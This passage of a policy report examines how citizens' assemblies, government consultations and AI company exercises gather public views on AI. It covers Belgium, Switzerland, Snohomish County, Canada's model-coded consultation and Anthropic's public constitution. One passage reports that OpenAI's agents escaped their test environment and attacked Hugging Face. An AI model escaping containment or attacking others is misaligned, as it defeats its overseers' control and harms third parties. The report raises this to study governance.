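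Belgium's government saw a similar change in 2024, when it held a panel on AI while it presided over the Council of the European Union. The 60 members filled in the same questionnaire at the start and the end, and the presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), gives average scores out of five. Trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, although the panel's first message to governments was that AI must help workers without replacing them. The presidency's report mentions no control group either.

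Petit and Oleart (2026), who attended all three weekends, report in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the organisers thought members had become too critical of AI in the early sessions, and changed the speakers for the last one to "re-balance" this. If organisers choose speakers to make members less critical, they can't treat the fall in worry as a finding about deliberation. Members may still have had good reasons to become less worried, such as learning that a fear was unfounded.

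### Who people trust to convene

Respondents to the Swiss survey trusted universities far more than companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

| Organisations | High or very high trust | Low or no trust |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 57% | 9% |
| Swiss public authorities | 42% | 16% |
| Technology companies | 10% | 50% |
| Social media companies | Barely 2% | 83% |

People who distrust universities may have thrown the letter away, so the 57 percent figure could be too high. But the gap is so large that a university would probably still be a more credible convener than an AI company. Assembly members rated the neutrality of EPFL's team 9.8 out of 11.

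But a university with an AI centre has an interest in what an assembly on AI recommends. The assembly at EPFL recommended public money for EPFL. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes an event at the university, which hosts Britain's national supercomputer. The recommendations included long-term funding for the supercomputer to match its status as critical national infrastructure. Both may be good uses of public money, but the conveners had an interest in the result, even though participants' support was sincere.

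### Other assemblies and the questions they answered

The Edinburgh event was a "stakeholder assembly" rather than a citizens' assembly. Its 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, academia, civic society and the wider public, and met for one day. In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, residents chosen by lottery met for three weekends in 2026 to advise the county council. The third forum, an "AI Risk Inquiry" by the peace group Project Save the World, lasted five weeks, and its members agreed on nine recommendations by consensus. The recommendations appear in Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026), which does not explain how the members came to take part.

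| Forum | Question or task | Members | Main risks in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2024 | How AI should develop in Europe, with what risks and opportunities, and what to focus on for five years | 60, by weighted lottery | Lost jobs, monopolies, environmental damage, deepfakes, decisions without human involvement |
| EPFL, 2025 | Residents' concerns about AI, and proposals for authorities and society | 40, by weighted lottery | Lost jobs, dependency, cybercrime, content of unknown origin |
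| Project Save the World, 2026 | The risks of AI | Selection not stated | Energy and water use, lost jobs, deception, misuse of open models, loss of human control |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | How the county should use AI | 29, by weighted lottery | Undisclosed use, errors, leaked data, decisions without human involvement |
| Edinburgh | How to carry out Scottish and British ambitions for AI | 99 stakeholders | Misuse of health data, unclear liability, poor skills |

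Only the members of the AI Risk Inquiry discussed at length whether developers know enough to keep AI under human control. They cited Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and wrote that pausing development until designers could build in a concern for human wellbeing would be ideal but unrealistic. They disagreed about open-weight models. Some wanted them as a check on concentrated power, while others accepted Hinton's argument that these models could help people manipulate dangerous viruses.

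The members' answer may have been shaped by the convener's question, which was about risk, and by their sources, who were scientists worried about extinction. The members may also have been worried already, since they had chosen to join a peace group's inquiry into AI risk. Choosing members by lottery would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Belgium's open question

The Belgian organisers tried not to impose a frame, so they gave no opening presentation on what AI is and let members' first reactions determine the themes. They also tried to correct for unequal participation by aiming half of their 16,200 invitation letters at people in less favourable social and economic circumstances. They received 1,170 positive replies, or 7.2 percent. All 60 people they chose turned up, and only three dropped out.

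Petit and Oleart argue that leaving out the introduction increased other influences on the members. Members got their first ideas from demonstrations of 15 AI applications and from a reading list that combined books by technology executives with dystopian fiction such as *Black Mirror*. More than 40 experts took part over the three weekends, mostly from research, consulting and business. Trade unions and data rights campaigners were absent. The panel's questions also assumed that AI would be developed further, so a member who wanted to stop it had no opportunity to express that view.

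Petit and Oleart call the result "citizenwashing", meaning that officials used the public to make an existing policy look more democratic. The panel's timing fits this description, because EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act two months before the first session. Some of its messages don't fit, because members objected that the Act treated deepfakes as a low risk and complained that governments ignored AI's environmental costs when they set climate goals. A notice from the Press Club Brussels presents these as concerns that EU policies do not sufficiently address.

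An official who wanted only praise would not have welcomed those messages. Still, the evidence from Belgium best fits a panel that was free to criticise the details of a policy but had no opportunity to question its direction. Petit and Oleart could follow only the French-speaking working groups, and they acknowledge that their account is partly subjective.

### Snohomish County's narrow question

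Journalists had found that city officials in Everett, the county's largest city, were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. Their reports led the county council to support an assembly. Civic Genius, a nonprofit programme, posted 15,000 letters. It delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and carers to reach people without a permanent address, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*.

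Some versions of the question were slanted. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* gives the question as how local government should use AI, while its earlier notice, *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, has how the county should use it "to make services more effective and efficient". Some members did not want the county to use AI at all. They then received a list of the AI tools it already had, which included licence-plate cameras and a system that suggests questions to emergency operators. "Why are we here if they're already using this", one of them asked, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026).

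Members heard from university professors, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from anyone who worked for the county. The county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Nate Nehring, a councillor who sponsored the project, had recommended sending people from the IT department. Several members wondered why they could not question the employees whose work they were regulating.

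Recommendations needed 80 percent support in an anonymous vote to pass, and 35 did. Members wanted humans to make all final decisions, county staff to disclose when they use AI to answer emails, and an independent board to classify each system by risk and audit it. A recommendation against using AI to replace whole departments fell short with 79 percent. KNKX counted 29 members, and if all of them voted, the recommendation failed by one vote (23 ÷ 29 = 79 percent, 24 ÷ 29 = 83 percent). The organisers and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* both report 40 members, but no whole number of votes out of 40 rounds to 79 percent.

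The clearest dispute over the list of risks was about the environment. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, told reporters that facilitators were "very dismissive" when members raised the effects of data centres, and kept steering them back to the assigned subject. In *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026), Jillian Youngblood, the director of Civic Genius, explained that an assembly has a "remit", the specific question on which the council wants guidance. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to print them as an appendix.

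This is close to the evidence of control that critics of "nondecision-making" wanted, although the facilitators acted openly and published the list. They also had a reasonable case, since a county controls its own email policy and members with only three weekends could easily have spent them on problems the council cannot solve.

The narrow remit probably made the recommendations more useful to the council. It would also have excluded the risk of losing control of frontier AI from discussion, even if all 29 members had been very worried about it.

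### Should assemblies discuss advanced AI?

An assembly could discuss frontier AI if a convener asked it to. The best argument for asking is that experts have no special authority on how much risk other people should run in return for better medicines. Polls are a poor substitute. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) points out that they give only broad indications of how the public would judge a particular rule.

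Whether an assembly can help depends on the task. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) distinguishes between tasks that people often confuse. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept. They can also judge afterwards whether an institution acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which takes speed and specialised knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. They cannot manage an emergency, but they can set limits in advance on what officials may do during one.

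In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. A year earlier, an assembly of forty residents could have recommended who should have the power to order a shutdown, for how long, and who should review the order. After the attack, the residents could have judged whether OpenAI had warned the public soon enough. They could not have worked out how the agents escaped, or decided that night what to switch off.

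Landemore and Tang think an assembly could help slow the AI race. They doubt that a rival government would trust evaluators engaged by a company, so they also want a witness that all sides find credible, and propose an assembly independent of companies and governments. Its members would still depend on inspectors for the facts, so the members' credibility would depend partly on who chose the inspectors. The assembly would represent the whole world, like the one the AI Risk Inquiry recommended.

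The philosopher Cristina Lafont has a more basic objection, which Petit and Oleart summarise. Everyone outside an assembly has to defer blindly to its few members, and "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." The Swiss and Belgian results strengthen this objection. Members' views changed over a few weekends while their neighbours heard none of the evidence, so the members may have represented the public less well at the end than when they were chosen by lottery. A defender would reply that an assembly is supposed to find out what people would think if they had time to study the matter. That is a good reason for a government to take the advice seriously, but not to treat it as the public's consent.

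Assembly members also depend more on speakers when the topic is advanced AI. Residents of Snohomish County could judge an automated telephone line from their own experience of trying to get an answer from a public office, but nobody has lived through the loss of control of a superhuman AI system. Members would have to rely on speakers whose estimates of the danger differ enormously, and a convener could probably change the outcome by inviting one more pessimist or sceptic. Letting each side choose some of the speakers would help.

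A convener could also ask members what they would allow if a new model had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and what they would allow if the chance were one in 20. Members would not have to decide which estimate was right, so their answers would remain useful while experts still disagreed about the probability.

The objection that assemblies are too slow for AI is weaker if they keep to values, which change more slowly than models do. But events can change priorities. The Swiss members met in November 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and they might give uncontrollable AI more attention today. A permanent assembly could return to the question, and the University of Edinburgh reports that participants in its event recommended one for Britain. It also cites a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, in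 which 60 percent of British adults felt they had no meaningful say in government decisions about AI.

### Ireland's missing assembly

Ireland would be an obvious place to try a citizens' assembly on AI. It has used assemblies on abortion and a similar convention on same-sex marriage, so its politicians know the format. A parliamentary committee on AI recommended an assembly in its first interim report, as one of 85 recommendations (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*). The committee wanted it to cover "Artificial Intelligence Digitalisation and Technology", according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*.

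The government had not set up a citizens' assembly by 9 June 2026, when the committee repeated its recommendation in a second interim report. The committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, belongs to Fine Gael, a party in the governing coalition. In the party's press release *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he urged ministers to act. He cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could affect up to 40 percent of Irish jobs, and a youth council's finding that children as young as 13 were worried about work and online safety.

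Those are good reasons to hold an assembly, but none of them concerns loss of control or other catastrophic risks. With a remit as wide as the committee's, members could easily spend every weekend discussing schools, hospitals and jobs. If ministers want advice on how much risk from frontier AI the public will accept, they will have to put that question in the remit.

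## Written consultations by governments

Instead of convening an assembly, a government can ask for written comments, which costs less and lets anybody take part. Officials publish questions with a deadline, usually alongside a background paper. People who hear about the call and have time to answer send comments. Officials or their software then sort the comments into themes, a step researchers call coding, and somebody writes a summary. Ministers decide what to adopt and may explain how the comments affected the decision.

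A concern can drop out at any of these steps. This does harm mainly because some concerns lose a much larger share of their potential comments than others. Suppose equal numbers of people worry about slow permits for data centres and about lost jobs. If those worried about permits are twice as likely to hear of the call, twice as likely to answer and twice as likely to find a question that fits, officials will receive eight times as many comments about permits as about jobs (2 × 2 × 2 = 8).

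Even a concern that reaches officials may change nothing. American agencies must consider the comments they receive before they issue a binding rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of their references to comments, agencies made no change to the binding text, and they may have cited those comments mainly to make the rule easier to defend in court. Governments have even more freedom to ignore comments on a national AI strategy, because it is not a binding rule.

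### Australia, the United States and Colombia

Aaronson and Moreno compared three consultations on AI by asking who heard about them, who answered and what officials did next.

| Consultation | Subject | Open for | Responses | Largest group | What officials published afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2023 | Safe and responsible AI | About two months | 510 | Individuals (36% of the 447 published) | A response that linked concerns to measures |
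| United States, 2024 | AI models that anyone can download | About five weeks | 326 | Individuals (74%) | A report that did not show how comments had affected it |
| Colombia, 2024 | A roadmap for adopting AI | Nine days | 73 | Academics (58%) | A final roadmap with no changes marked |

Colombia's science ministry released its draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The ministry issued the final roadmap six days after the deadline, with the same structure as the draft. It told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones. This is possible with only 73 responses, but readers cannot check whether it happened.

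The American consultation was better documented but hard to answer. It had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Officials promoted it mainly through speeches at Washington think tanks and a notice in the government's official journal, so, unsurprisingly, many respondents already had a stake in the subject.

Australia put more effort into consulting people, also holding a virtual town hall with 345 participants and 11 smaller roundtables. The consultation overlapped with a royal commission's report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded repayments from welfare recipients, and the scandal may have encouraged people to respond. The government later explained which concerns had led to which measures. It replied to suggestions from the software company Salesforce and an anonymous individual, and set up a temporary expert group to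 design safeguards.

Aaronson and Moreno fault all three governments for not really changing their policies in response, but by their own evidence Australia came much closer than the other two. It set up a temporary advisory group, which was a modest result, but people who had asked for expert oversight could at least see what the government had done about their request.

### Ten thousand comments on the American AI Action Plan

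The White House received far more comments in 2025, when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. According to NITRD, the federal research programme that helped run the consultation, the plan was meant to sustain America's "AI dominance" and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. Respondents could disagree with these aims, but the government had already announced them.

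The think tank IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) found that 93 percent of the 10,068 submissions came from individuals, and that about 95 percent of those concerned copyright. Many were from people worried about artists. Over 90 percent of the individual submissions were very short, negative and, in IFP's judgement, without substance. IFP therefore took its 4,784 policy recommendations from 721 submissions by organisations. Of these, 1,129 concerned infrastructure and 605 concerned evidence of AI's risks, a subject that frontier model developers tended to avoid.

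The White House's July 2025 plan does not mention copyright. *AI in every home*, by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with the comments from 755 organisations. The White House took up their calls for AI education, more data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and companies, but left out a national privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses, which many organisations had also requested. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used software to identify the main topics in the submissions and the plan. It concluded that the plan mostly reflects the concerns of the private sector and gives less representation to those of individuals.

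The White House had stated its aims before anyone commented, so the resemblance does not prove that companies persuaded it. Some of the plan evidently came from within the administration, since IAPP also found priorities in it that few organisations had raised, such as preventing "woke AI".

Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 substantial comments from 40 federal calls related to AI and found that, at equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. For written comments, this counts against the theory that companies gain influence by supplying regulators with more technical evidence than anyone else can. But companies can also lobby, testify and speak to the press. Individuals cited the fewest sources, which may put them at a disadvantage, since respondents in a survey of 115 former environmental regulators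 said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

Coding comments can exclude some individuals' views altogether. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) used a language model to sort the comments on the Action Plan by type of organisation and view of AI. The model was instructed to discard comments without meaningful policy input, and it removed 485. In one of these, the commenter wrote that AI "has no place in the future of America" and called it a scam. That comment gives a view on whether the country should pursue AI at all, although it doesn't help anyone choose between two regulations.

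Carvão and colleagues published their instructions to the model, so readers can see other details of the coding. The "civil society" category, for example, includes individuals, civil rights groups, the bank JPMorgan and the aircraft maker Boeing, which makes their contrast between civil society and the technology industry harder to interpret. The submissions also cannot be a representative snapshot of American opinion, as Carvão and colleagues call them, because about 95 percent of the individuals who wrote were concerned with a single issue.

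### Canada's 26 questions

Canada's consultation on a new AI strategy ran from 1 to 31 October 2025. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, conducted it for Evan Solomon, the country's first AI minister, while an expert task force worked on the same subjects. The government published enough about the consultation for outsiders to examine almost every step.

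ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the official summary, lists 26 questions under eight headings. Fourteen came under research and talent, adoption, commercialisation, and the growth of Canadian companies. One of these was "What supports would make our champions own the podium?" Safe AI and public trust had three questions, as did each of the remaining headings, education, infrastructure and security.

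In *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest*, Jenna Fung complained on behalf of the campaign group OpenMedia that the government had asked "almost nothing" about harms and risks. This is a slight exaggeration. The government asked one question about how to build trust in AI while addressing its risks and another about emerging security risks, and it mentioned AI's limitations and biases in a third. But none of its questions mentioned lost jobs, environmental damage or the use of artists' work, and it did not ask whether Canada should keep AI out of some areas of life.

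Respondents raised these subjects anyway, because the questions were open-ended. But ISED arranged its summary of the online responses by the same eight headings. Environmental concerns appear under seven of them but have no heading of their own, so readers have to piece together how widespread they were.

Human extinction and loss of control over AI do not appear in the summary. Perhaps few respondents mentioned these risks, or the analysts coded them under a broader theme such as safety.

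### Who answered and who stayed away

More than 11,300 people took part and gave more than 64,600 answers, so the average participant answered fewer than six of the 26 questions. Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, argues in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that many of the questions required specialised knowledge.

Individuals made up 83 percent of participants. Only 28 percent gave their age and 16 percent their sector. Of the 1,860 who named a sector, 35 percent worked in information technology or cybersecurity and 15 percent in arts, entertainment and recreation. Quebec has more than a fifth of Canada's population but accounted for only 7.6 percent of those who gave a location.

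In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Teresa Scassa points out that a short deadline favours people with time and resources over small businesses, charities and anyone with a full workload. The government gave the public a month to respond and did not extend it, although the task force's reports did not come out until early February. Scassa also writes that the task force had no Black members until a group of Black scholars objected, after which the government added a law student.

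More than 150 organisations and individuals signed an open letter asking for more time, a fairer task force and different questions. According to Scassa, the group behind the letter announced a boycott. A boycott denies the government some legitimacy, but it also removes critics from the responses officials count. OpenMedia, which had signed the letter, sent ministers a submission in November based on its own survey of 3,020 people. Respondents were more worried about AI's risks than hopeful about its benefits, but neither they nor the people who answered the government's survey were a representative sample of Canadians.

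### How four language models read 64,600 answers

ISED says it first analysed the answers with SimpleSurvey, a survey tool that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment. It then built a "classification pipeline" from four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed the work at several stages, and ISED reports that the pipeline put at least 90 percent of answers into the right category. Outside research experts advised on the method and suggested a way to use the task force's reports to search for minority opinions. ISED used the models' output to draft the summary and copied some of that output directly. It calls the result "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time" and says the process was months faster than traditional methods.

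An accuracy of 90 percent would leave up to 6,460 of the 64,600 answers in the wrong category. This matters little for a theme that thousands of people raised. But if a theme appeared in only 1 percent of answers, or 646, the models could misfile all of them and still sort about 99 percent of the total correctly. The overall accuracy therefore does not show how accurately the models sorted rare concerns, and ISED gives no separate figure for them.

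Summarising may lose minority views even when the sorting is accurate. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* describes a 2025 test in which summaries by 18 language models systematically under-represented minority positions. Researchers collected written opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, and had language models summarise them. They then asked 4,500 other people to write their own opinion and rate how well a summary represented it. They trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score the 18 models' summaries.

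The judge's scores matched human ratings imperfectly, with a correlation of about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. ISED's pipeline also differed in sorting the answers before anyone summarised them. That should keep small themes from being lost, if someone then reports how large each theme is.

ISED did not report how many respondents raised each theme. According to its summary, respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for talent and "many" warned of an AI bubble. Attard-Frost complains that ISED also left out the instructions it gave the models, the criteria for each category and the procedure for human checks. The summary includes calls for both strict regulation and streamlined rules, but doesn't show which were more common. Attard-Frost calls the effect a "false consensus".

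To its credit, the government published the answers themselves, without names, along with the task force's reports. Aaronson and Moreno had left Canada out of their comparison partly because it did not usually publish comments. Scassa suspects that other departments already use language models on consultations without disclosing it, and thinks publishing the data immediately should become standard practice.

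### What the recounts found

The Canadian technology publication BetaKit calculated the missing numbers from the published data. For *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, its journalists listed words for four themes and used a program to search for them. They found language about economic benefits in 35.6 percent of entries and about harms in 34.6 percent. Later, the article gives 35 percent for economic growth and 32 percent for ethical harms, without explaining the differences. Environmental harms appeared in 27 percent of entries and productivity in 21 percent.

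In both sets of figures, respondents wrote about harms nearly as often as about economic growth, which is hard to tell from the official summary. But a keyword count does not measure opinion. BetaKit counted "ethical" as a sign of concern about harm, so a company promoting its AI as ethical would count as concerned. It counted "automation" under productivity, so "automation will cost me my job" would count as interest in productivity. It would miss someone who described losing work to a chatbot without using any of the listed words. The government also used words such as "ethically" and "investment" in its questions, and respondents may have repeated them.

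BetaKit took its four themes from the government's summary, so it could not find concerns that the summary left out. Its recount has no figure for loss of control, for example. It also begins by describing what "Canadians" think, although the data cover only people who chose to respond. When BetaKit asked how the government had weighted the responses, a spokesperson for Solomon pointed to the summary and the data file but did not answer.

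The government's summary also made the task force's advice blander. For *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist had ChatGPT and Perplexity, another AI service, summarize all 32 of the task force's reports, then compared the results with the government's summary. The experts' most important disagreement was about regulation. Some wanted the government to act quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI, handicap Canadian companies and cover technology that Canada does not control. The official summary makes trust and safety look like settled aims. It also leaves out most of the experts' warnings that Canada was moving too slowly.

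Geist's method has the same weakness as ISED's, since a language model's summary can include a disagreement that doesn't exist as easily as it can play down a real one. But he named his tools and shared ChatGPT's summary, and anyone can check his claims against the reports. Scassa observes that people also put a favourable slant on results, so the slant may not come from the models.

Scassa found a similar change between the body of the summary and its conclusion. In the body, respondents ask for "meaningful regulation" and for penalties when companies break the rules on generative AI. The conclusion reports a general consensus on certification standards, independent audits and AI education. Without a legal framework, these would amount to little more than self-regulation. Scassa calls this a convenient consensus around what the government probably intended anyway. She slightly overstates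 the case, because the conclusion still includes a call for strict liability laws, under security.

### The People's Consultation

Some of the people behind the open letter organised their own People's Consultation on AI in early 2026. They gave local groups a guide to holding discussions at work, at school or in their free time. Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reports that the organisers sent the submissions to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March.

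Several submissions raised the loss of jobs and income, and one group suggested taxing companies that benefit from AI. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association asked for mandatory human rights assessments of AI in public services and for openness about its use in immigration, policing and national security. Other submissions discussed a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had deactivated the attacker's ChatGPT account beforehand but had not told the police. A parents' group objected that public discussion treats AI as inevitable.

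The total of 65 is far smaller than 11,300, but the two are not directly comparable because one submission could report the views of a whole group. The results show that a different convener can get much more specific proposals about rights, policing and immigration than those in ISED's summary. They cannot show what most Canadians wanted, because the organisers attracted people who distrusted the official process.

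### The strategy of June 2026

In ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026, Solomon writes of the participants that the strategy "reflects their voices, their concerns, and their ambitions". Comparing the strategy with the official summary gives that claim mixed support.

| What respondents asked for | What the strategy contains |
|---|---|
| AI education for everyone | Free introductory training for all Canadians |
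| Canadian-controlled computing | A public supercomputer and support for large data centres |
| Risk-based rules and strict regulation of generative AI | New privacy and online-safety laws, but no law specific to AI |
| Independent audits and certification standards | A certification programme for trustworthy products, and money for technical standards |
| Clear disclosure of AI use | A promise to work on transparency, including watermarks |
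| Consent and payment for creators | C$50 million to help creators use AI |
| Less environmental damage | Clean electricity and environmental standards for data centres |

Requests for education and infrastructure mostly led to programmes with budgets or targets, but requests to place duties on AI companies were less successful. The promised laws could still matter a great deal, since the government says they will give people legal tools against deepfakes, make chatbots safer and protect children's data. But Geist points out in *AI for All, Details to Follow* that privacy and online-safety laws do not cover every danger, such as automated hiring decisions or police use of AI. He also notes that certification will be voluntary and that companies will not have to disclose which works they used to train their models.

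Geist thinks the government was right not to copy the European Union's AI Act, which other countries have not widely adopted and the EU has struggled to put into practice. He would have preferred a narrower law on transparency. In February, after reading the summary, he had expected audits and risk-based regulation to become key parts of the strategy.

The consultation probably had little effect on the decision to avoid AI-specific regulation. An earlier AI bill had died in 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session, and Solomon began his work on the strategy by saying that the previous government had "over-indexed" on regulation. The strategy is consistent with that view. ISED does not trace the strategy's measures back to particular comments, although the promise attached to "consult" on the IAP2 Spectrum would require it to. Because the summary listed conflicting requests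 without giving numbers, the government could have used it to support a much stricter strategy or a much looser one.

Advanced AI gets some attention. The government will spend C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which will track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models. The government also promises to work with frontier AI companies against cyberattacks and threats to national security, and to support research on models designed for safety. By comparison, small and medium-sized companies will get C$700 million worth of affordable computing. Safety research may need less money than computing, so the gap does not prove that the government considers safety unimportant.

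These measures may have come more from existing institutions than from the public's answers. The AI Safety Institute existed before the strategy, which also praises LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to develop safer AI systems. A concern missing from a consultation's summary can still influence policy if well-placed experts have the same concern.

The strategy also reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. ISED presents this as part of a problem of low trust and poor understanding that holds back the use of AI. Some of those Canadians may change their minds once they know more about the technology, but others may have thought carefully about the danger and want the government to reduce it. The consultation asked how Canada should address AI's risks and mitigate future security threats, but none of its 26 questions mentioned a threat to humanity.

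## Company-run consultations and plans for a global assembly

AI companies have consulted the public several times since 2022, mostly on narrower subjects than whether AI threatens humanity. Unlike a government, a company that asks that question has a product at stake, because people may tell it to build less.

AI companies have two large advantages in running consultations. They can reach far more people. The organisers of the Swiss assembly posted 7,000 letters to find 40 members, whereas ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to Landemore. Companies can also act on what they hear by retraining their models, without needing a new law. But they choose the question, keep the answers and decide whether to act on them.

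| Consultation | Participants | Subject | Was danger from advanced AI open for discussion? | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | Rules for a chatbot | Only as a rule for the chatbot | Trained a test model, and later added one principle to Claude's constitution |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | At least 500 required for each of ten projects | How AI models should behave | Not among the suggested questions | Formed a team to collect public input |
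| Meta's Community Forums, 2022 to 2024 | Nearly 6,500, then more than 1,000 each time | Bullying in virtual reality, then generative AI | Not among the reported topics | Unclear |
| Anthropic's interviews, December 2025 | 80,508 Claude users | Hopes and fears about AI | Yes, if the user raised it | Planned more research |

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of principles. During training, a model compares two possible answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Anthropic's employees wrote the list in use in 2023. To find out what the public would write, the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit.

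For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited a sample of American adults that was representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's shorter account, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation.

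Software then sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, A and B, and Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of support:

score = (share of A who agree) × (share of B who agree)

The public constitution included statements that scored at least about 0.72, which gave it as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own. A statement that 86 percent of each group agreed with would score 0.74 and pass. One that 99 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other agreed with would score 0.69 and fail, although its average support was nearly as high. This threshold protects the smaller group, but it also removes the statements people disagree about most. The rejected statements included one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

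Some of the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) concern danger from advanced AI. One is a preference for answers that are "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", and another is for answers less likely to threaten or eradicate humanity. Anthropic's employees had already written several principles of this kind.

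Hardly anyone would vote against a rule that a chatbot should not eradicate humanity, but people disagree about how much risk of catastrophe a company should be allowed to take, and no rule for a chatbot's answers can settle that. The moderators removed statements they considered irrelevant, so they would probably have removed a demand that Anthropic stop training larger models. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not seek public input on how companies are governed, and that their method could distract from efforts to do so.

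Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Landemore treats this as evidence that public input can improve a model. The evidence is fairly weak, since Anthropic called the difference small, and Huang and colleagues report that human raters found the in-house model slightly more harmless.

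The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. According to the company's 2024 model card for Claude 3, one new principle, on respect for disability rights, came from the experiment. But Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the company's new constitution, published in January 2026, with help from outside experts and the model itself.

### OpenAI's grants and Meta's forums

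OpenAI paid other people to run consultations. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratically deciding what rules AI systems should follow. It suggested eight questions, such as when a chatbot may give medical advice and whether it should offer emotional support. The question closest to catastrophic risk was what kinds of content developers should restrict, which could include instructions for making a weapon.

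Teams could write their own questions, but OpenAI limited the programme to rules for how models behave because it could test such rules by comparing two versions of a model. OpenAI did not promise to follow the results. The same document calls for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems and of decisions to release them, but the suggested questions did not cover either topic.

According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), some teams found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and many found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. One team produced guidelines that had more than 72 percent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, even on vaccine information.

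OpenAI then formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements, and it chose which ones to act on.

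In an earlier pilot, in June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI addressed danger more directly by asking Americans which AI risks concerned them most and drawing up a ranked list. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes the plan to use the list in testing models and setting the criteria for releasing them. A list that could stop a release would give the public far more power than a rule about medical advice, but OpenAI commits itself to very little by saying it intends to be "informed" by the list.

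Meta's Community Forums involved more discussion. In 2022, Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team to bring nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries into small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, were about generative AI. Landemore says the topics included chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivity and data storage, but does not mention any change Meta made as a result.

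Siu, the Stanford lab's associate director, does not seem to think the forums opened up Meta's decisions very much. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) cites reports about Meta's internal AI guidelines as a reminder that a small group often sets the rules for AI in private.

### What 80,508 users raised

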